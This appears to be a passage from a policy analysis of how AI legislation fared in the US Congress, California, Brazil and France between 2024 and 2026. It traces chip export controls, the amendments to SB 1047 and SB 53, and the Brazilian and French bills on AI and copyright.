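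Supporters of preemption asked for less each time, and in 2026 they offered something in exchange. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called the draft a "generational mistake", saying it would turn the minimum standard set by state laws into a maximum. His group had already paid for advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risks but thought its protections were too weak to justify overriding the states.

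The revised bill that Trahan put forward by December would not override stronger state laws. The elections also changed the prospects for preemption. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats' new Senate majority at 56 to 44 or more and expect them to control the House too. Democrats also won a majority of state governorships for the first time since 2011. More state AI laws may follow, which would strengthen the industry's case for a single standard while the party most sympathetic to it loses control of Congress.

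### Chip controls in the defence bill

Congress has also used the defence bill to try to restrict AI. In 2025 members added the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. The chipmaker Nvidia openly lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it in closed talks. This is fairly strong evidence of industry influence, although the White House may have been strong enough to remove it without Nvidia's help.

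Supporters returned with three bills in 2026. Sen. Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that all three would go into the managers' amendment to the Senate's defence bill, a large package of changes that the senators in charge of the bill agree on in advance. In the House, the Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of them as separate bills. As Faisal describes them in December:

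- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track the location of advanced chips or monitor their stocks, so that officials could detect smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar controls.

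These rules would add limits on AI, but their main purpose is to keep China, a military and economic rival, from catching up. They would not make AI products sold in America any safer. They are cautious only in that Congress wants to prevent harm from China's use of AI.

Industry groups opposed the bills. In early September the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, urged congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. It argued that foreign customers would stop trusting American products if they believed the US government controlled those products. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) notes that Anthropic was an exception to this opposition. The Dutch government also objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines.

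Negotiators later softened that bill. The earlier text banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the revised text would allow it with American permission. The change moved the bill closer to what ASML and its government wanted, although Faisal does not report who persuaded the negotiators.

Some senators also sought to use the defense bill to create an antitrust exemption for AI. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that the idea had gained importance because of the debate over AI safety. Antitrust law can punish competitors for agreeing to limit what they produce, so AI companies might need an exemption before they could jointly slow development.

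### Where the 2026 bill stands

The House Armed Services Committee approved its defence bill on 4 June, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own by 17 June. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had not moved beyond committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Senate leaders had postponed it until after the elections.

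The delay probably helped the chip bills. In November a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset drew attention to the company's sales. Lau and colleagues also describe licensing records, released by a Republican committee chair, which show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had been shipped. The administration still resisted new limits. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

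Export controls fall under the Senate Banking Committee, so its chair, Tim Scott, had a say over whether the three bills could go into the package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that he supported them for the first time on 3 December. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Scott could therefore have kept the bills out even though leaders of both houses had already accepted them.

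Scott gave his approval shortly before a televised hearing at which senators questioned Huang. Jim Banks, the Republican behind the AI Overwatch Act, accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to fight his bill the year before. Nvidia had won when the argument took place mostly in private but was losing now that the public was watching, as Schattschneider's theory of private disputes would predict. But the new evidence about chip sales had also given legislators a better reason to act.

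As of 4 December, leaders had agreed to include the chip bills in the defence bill but had not published its final text, which they expected to release within days. Both houses still had to vote on the bill. If they pass it, President Trump can block the chip controls only by vetoing the whole bill. He vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

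## Committees and upper chambers in California, Brazil and France

In August 2024 a finance committee in California rewrote a major AI safety bill without debating the changes in public. In Brazil and France, the upper chambers each wrote an AI bill, which the lower chambers then delayed.

Voters elect both houses of California's legislature from districts of equal population, so only its committees are non-majoritarian in the sense used here. Brazil's Senate has three members for each state, whatever its size. In France, local councillors choose most senators.

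### California's suspense file

Each house in California has an appropriations committee, which examines bills that would cost the state money. If a bill's cost exceeds a fairly low threshold ($150,000 in the Assembly, the lower house), the committee puts it on its "suspense file". Weeks later, the committee decides on all the bills in the file at a single hearing. This lets members compare the bills' costs with one another and with the state budget.

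The Assembly committee had 315 bills to decide on 15 August 2024, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), a transcript of the hearing. That is too many to debate in a morning. An earlier CalMatters transcript shows that when the committee puts a bill on the suspense file, members of the public may give only their name, organisation and position on it. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Suspense File* (2024) gives each bill one line with its author, subject and result, such as "Do pass as amended" or "Hold in committee".

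A bill that the committee holds normally goes no further that year, and no member has to vote against it on the record. The chair, the bill's author, party leaders and lobbyists bargain beforehand. The committee was still using this procedure on 13 August 2026, when it dealt with another 293 bills.

### What the committee changed in SB 1047

SB 1047 was a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take precautions against disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

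The bill met little resistance at first. The Senate's appropriations committee put it on its suspense file on 6 May 2024 and released it ten days later, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. Two Assembly committees then approved it 8 to 0 and 9 to 1. By the summer, AI companies, investors and several members of Congress were campaigning against it.

The Assembly's appropriations committee released the bill on 15 August with these changes:

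| Subject | Before | After | Who had asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties before any harm | The attorney general could sue over unsafe practices | Only after harm or an imminent threat, though a court could still order a company to stop | Anthropic |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board inside an existing agency | Anthropic |
| Safety statements | Certified under penalty of perjury | Public statements without criminal liability | Start-up investors, who warned that developers could go to prison |
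| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against disaster | "Reasonable care" | AI developers, including Anthropic |
| Adapting someone else's model | Could make a company responsible as a developer | No such responsibility below $10 million of spending | Start-ups and open-source developers |

All five changes made the bill less cautious. They would have left the public at somewhat higher risk, while giving AI developers fewer duties and saving the state the expense of a new division. The first change mattered most, because a fine after a disaster can deter a company but can't undo the disaster. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough about AI safety to write detailed rules in advance, and that companies facing liability would have good reason to find out what worked.

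The evidence of industry influence here is unusually good. Anthropic had set out its requests in a letter in July, and Wiener said the amendments met the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry, though not every request. The finance committee's job is to limit spending, so cost is a plausible second reason for removing the new division, but it hardly explains why the committee changed the legal standard of care or the rule on perjury.

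Wiener may also have accepted the changes to win over the governor, Gavin Newsom. Anthropic decided that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but OpenAI still opposed it. Both houses passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. The veto left California without a law on the subject, so the committee's changes never took effect.

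### A second attempt with SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, and this time the bill became stricter in the Assembly. The version the Senate passed in the spring mainly contained protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for a public computing cluster. In June, experts whom Newsom had convened after his veto recommended more openness about advanced models. In July, while the bill was before the Assembly's committees, Wiener added requirements that large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

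The appropriations committee released SB 53 from the suspense file in late August, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut down a model, nor does it make them liable for failing to take reasonable care. The July version had required independent audits from 2030, but this requirement was removed before the final vote. It is much less clear who wanted the audits removed than who wanted the changes to SB 1047.

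| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Text on reaching the Assembly | Duty to prevent disasters, with a new regulator | Whistleblower protection and public computing |
| Text on leaving the Assembly | Narrower duty, no new division | The same, plus published safety plans and incident reports |
| Who asked for the main changes | Anthropic, investors and start-ups | The governor's expert group |
| Who bears the cost | The public, through higher risk | Large AI developers |
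| Result | Vetoed | Law |

The same kind of committee stage therefore preceded a weaker bill one year and a stricter one the next. Both bills moved closer to something the governor might sign. His veto seems to have shaped them more than the suspense file did, though the file let Wiener's opponents negotiate in private, with the threat that the committee would hold the bill.

### How Brazil's Senate started its own bill

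Brazil's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, was the first to pass an AI bill, a short list of principles with few binding duties. A commission of jurists drafted a new bill in 2022, and Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it the following year as bill 2338/2023. RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* lists it as one of at least four AI bills that a temporary Senate committee was about to examine in August 2023. Like the EU's AI Act, the jurists' draft imposed heavier duties on riskier systems.

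Starting a new bill also gave the Senate more power, because in Brazil the house where a bill begins has the last word on the other house's amendments. Senators can reject the deputies' changes, which gives them the advantage of making the final offer, as in the veto model. If they had rewritten the Chamber's bill instead, deputies could have rejected their changes.

The temporary committee was due to vote in July 2024, but its chair, Carlos Viana, postponed the vote, and the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, presented another version of the bill on 28 November. The main remaining dispute was about passages that required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. Brasil de Fato (2024) reports that Gomes, who belonged to the main opposition party, removed some of these passages under a deal between the government and the opposition. The committee approved the bill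 on 5 December and the full Senate passed it on 10 December, after senators proposed about 200 amendments.

| Subject | Text before | Text the Senate passed | Who asked | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content on social media | High-risk in the committee's drafts of 2024 | No longer on the high-risk list | Opposition senators | Social media users |
| Disinformation | AI systems had to protect the integrity of information | Some of these passages removed | Opposition senators | People who receive false information |
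| Creators' pay | No duty to pay in the jurists' draft | Payment for commercial use of protected works in AI development | Musicians, publishers and royalty societies | AI developers |

The jurists had not put recommendation systems on their high-risk list. The temporary committee added them in 2024 and then removed them. On social media, the final bill is therefore less cautious than the committee's own drafts, but no less cautious than the text the committee received.

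Large platforms wanted these cuts and benefited from them, but the evidence that platforms caused the cuts is thin. Google had lobbied on the subject before, using its Brazilian home page in 2023 to campaign against a separate bill on disinformation. Opposition senators also had their own objection, which was that officials might use such rules to censor political speech. One speaker in the Senate insisted that members were not voting on the disinformation bill, according to a Senado Federal transcript. The committee used a symbolic vote, which records no names.

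Creators kept their gains in the same negotiations. The bill would make developers disclose the protected works they use, let owners refuse, and pay them when the use is commercial, with exceptions for purposes such as non-commercial research. Individual musicians are scattered, but labels and royalty societies are well organised, as they were in the British copyright dispute. It also helped that the pay rules did not divide the government from the opposition as the disinformation rules did.

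### The Chamber of Deputies takes its time

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy who had steered Brazil's tax reform, as rapporteur of a special committee, according to Congresso em Foco. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a civil society group, counted 12 public hearings on the bill between May and September. Outside groups had far more opportunity to explain their views at these than at a suspense hearing in California.

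The hearings did not lead to a quick vote. In June 2026 Motta postponed it, saying that deputies were still working on the text and needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The Senate has the last word, so deputies have good reason to find out what it would accept. But a Chamber president who wanted to keep the bill from passing could give the same explanation. In late August, during an election campaign, Ribeiro was still the bill's rapporteur (PB Agora, 2026, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*).

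Brazil has no general AI law while the Chamber waits to act. The delay spares developers the duty to pay creators but leaves them without settled rules.

### The French Senate's presumption of use

In France, as in Britain, copyright owners struggle to prove that an AI company has copied their work. The training summaries required by the AI Act are of limited help, because developers have to name only the top 10 per cent of the internet domains they copied from, measured by the amount of content, under the Commission's template. A developer that copied from a million domains could leave out 900,000, probably including an illustrator's small website.

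The French culture and economy ministries brought AI companies and rights holders together for talks in June 2025, but the talks failed. Six senators from several parties then proposed a change to the rules of evidence, in Darcos, Evren and colleagues (2025), *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’exploitation des contenus culturels*. Under their bill, a copyright case would have three steps:

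1. The owner shows a clue that makes it plausible that the developer used the work. For example, a chatbot might reproduce long passages of a novel, or the developer might have downloaded a pirate library that contained it.
2. The court presumes that the developer used the work, unless the developer proves otherwise.
3. The court decides whether that use was lawful.

The developer could still win at the last step. A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. AI companies rely on this exception to train their models, but many rights holders deny that it covers training. The EU's highest court may settle the question in early 2027, in a case from Hungary.

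The Senate asked for advice from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also advises on draft laws. The Conseil found no conflict between the bill and the constitution or EU law. On 1 April 2026 the Senate's culture committee adopted five amendments, all suggested by the Conseil, according to Maurel (2026) in *Rapport n° 2864*. The committee confined the presumption to civil cases, made clear that it applied to the provider of an AI model or system, and extended it to cases already in court. The other changes were mostly technical. The full Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April.

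Under the coding rule used earlier, the Senate's change counts as more cautious than the existing law, which requires the copyright owner to prove the copying. Authors' societies, publishers and the press asked for the change. Most of the burden would fall on AI developers, who would need to keep better records of their training data.

The unanimous vote is weaker evidence of commitment than it looks, because the French Senate rarely makes the final decision. If the two chambers disagree, the government can ask the National Assembly, the directly elected lower house, to decide. Senators could please the cultural world knowing that the Assembly would have to deal with the technology companies.

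### Arguments over the presumption

AI companies told France's National Assembly that they could not prove a particular work was absent from billions of pieces of data. Emmanuel Maurel, the left-wing MP who wrote the committee's report, replied that a company is responsible for knowing what goes into its product. Béatrice Piron, a centre-right MP, thought an ordinary register of training data would be enough.

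Jean Bodart, another MP, said that style alone is poor evidence that a model was trained on a writer's work, because the model may have learned the style from other people's imitations or discussions of it. He also noted that a developer could give the judge an incomplete copy of its data. He still supported the bill, because without it the whole burden of proof falls on authors, who cannot see the data.

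Companies also warned of a flood of lawsuits. Maurel expected more licences instead, because a company that fears losing in court has a reason to pay beforehand. Two other MPs, both supporters of the bill, said that the prospect of the law had already brought some companies back to negotiations. If they are right, the Senate's vote has had some effect even without a law.

As in Britain, large copyright owners could make better use of the new rule than individual creators. Anthropic settled an American case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and few novelists would pay a lawyer to pursue $3,000. Sarah Legrain, a radical-left MP who supported the bill, warned against relying on royalty societies alone to rescue artists. She cited figures showing that 60 per cent of French artists and authors reported earning less than the minimum wage.

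### How the National Assembly ran out of time twice

The Assembly's culture committee approved the Senate's text without changes on 2 June 2026. Maurel had argued that any amendment would send the bill back to the Senate, and that only an identical text could become law before Parliament suspended its work for the 2027 presidential election.

The far-right National Rally opposed the bill. Its speaker, Roger Chudeau, said that France would protect its culture better by becoming an industrial power in AI than by putting up legal barriers that drove investors away. He cited evidence from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral. President Macron's party, EPR, was divided. Céline Calvez supported the bill, but several of her colleagues tried to narrow it:

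- Thevenot (2026), in *Amendement n° AC15*, wanted to require several serious and consistent clues instead of one.
- Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement n° AC9*, wanted to exempt companies that meet the AI Act's transparency duties. A developer could then have escaped the presumption by publishing the same summary that leaves out most small websites.
- Midy (2026), in *Amendement n° 28*, wanted to cover only AI intended to generate artistic or cultural content. The stated aim was to leave out AI that does not compete with artists, but a general chatbot might have escaped as well.

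The committee adopted neither Thevenot's limit nor Bothorel's. Midy proposed his on 5 June, for the debate in the full Assembly. For debating time, the bill's supporters had to rely on the days reserved for smaller parties, when a group chooses the agenda but debate stops at midnight. The Communist-led group included the bill in its day on 11 June. Two days earlier, the single-article bill already faced more than a hundred amendments, according to Burnod (2026), in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*. At three minutes each, a hundred amendments take five hours. The Assembly never reached the bill, and Scam, a society of authors, accused former prime minister Gabriel Attal (EPR) of organising its abandonment.

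The Socialists put the bill on their own agenda for 19 November. Mistral and Afnum, a trade body for the digital industry, campaigned against it again, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). Industry representatives also warned that some AI models might leave France, but Boero (2026) points out in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* that they named none. The bill slipped to seventh place on the day's agenda. The culture committee backed a compromise amendment on 18 November, and the National Rally responded with a series of amendments to that compromise. Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) reports that the Assembly ran out of time again.

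The number of amendments to such a short bill is good evidence that some MPs wanted to delay it, but weaker evidence that companies caused the delay. Chudeau openly used Mistral's arguments, and the result suited the company, which a French publisher accuses of using more than 200 of its books. But EPR and the National Rally also wanted France to have a strong AI industry, and could have reached the same position without lobbying.

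The two French chambers did the opposite of what critics of upper chambers usually expect. The indirectly elected Senate passed the rule that AI companies opposed, in public and without a dissenting vote, while a minority in the directly elected Assembly used up the time available for it. Supporters now need another place on the agenda. If MPs adopt the compromise, the Senate will have to vote again, and Parliament will soon stop work for the presidential election.
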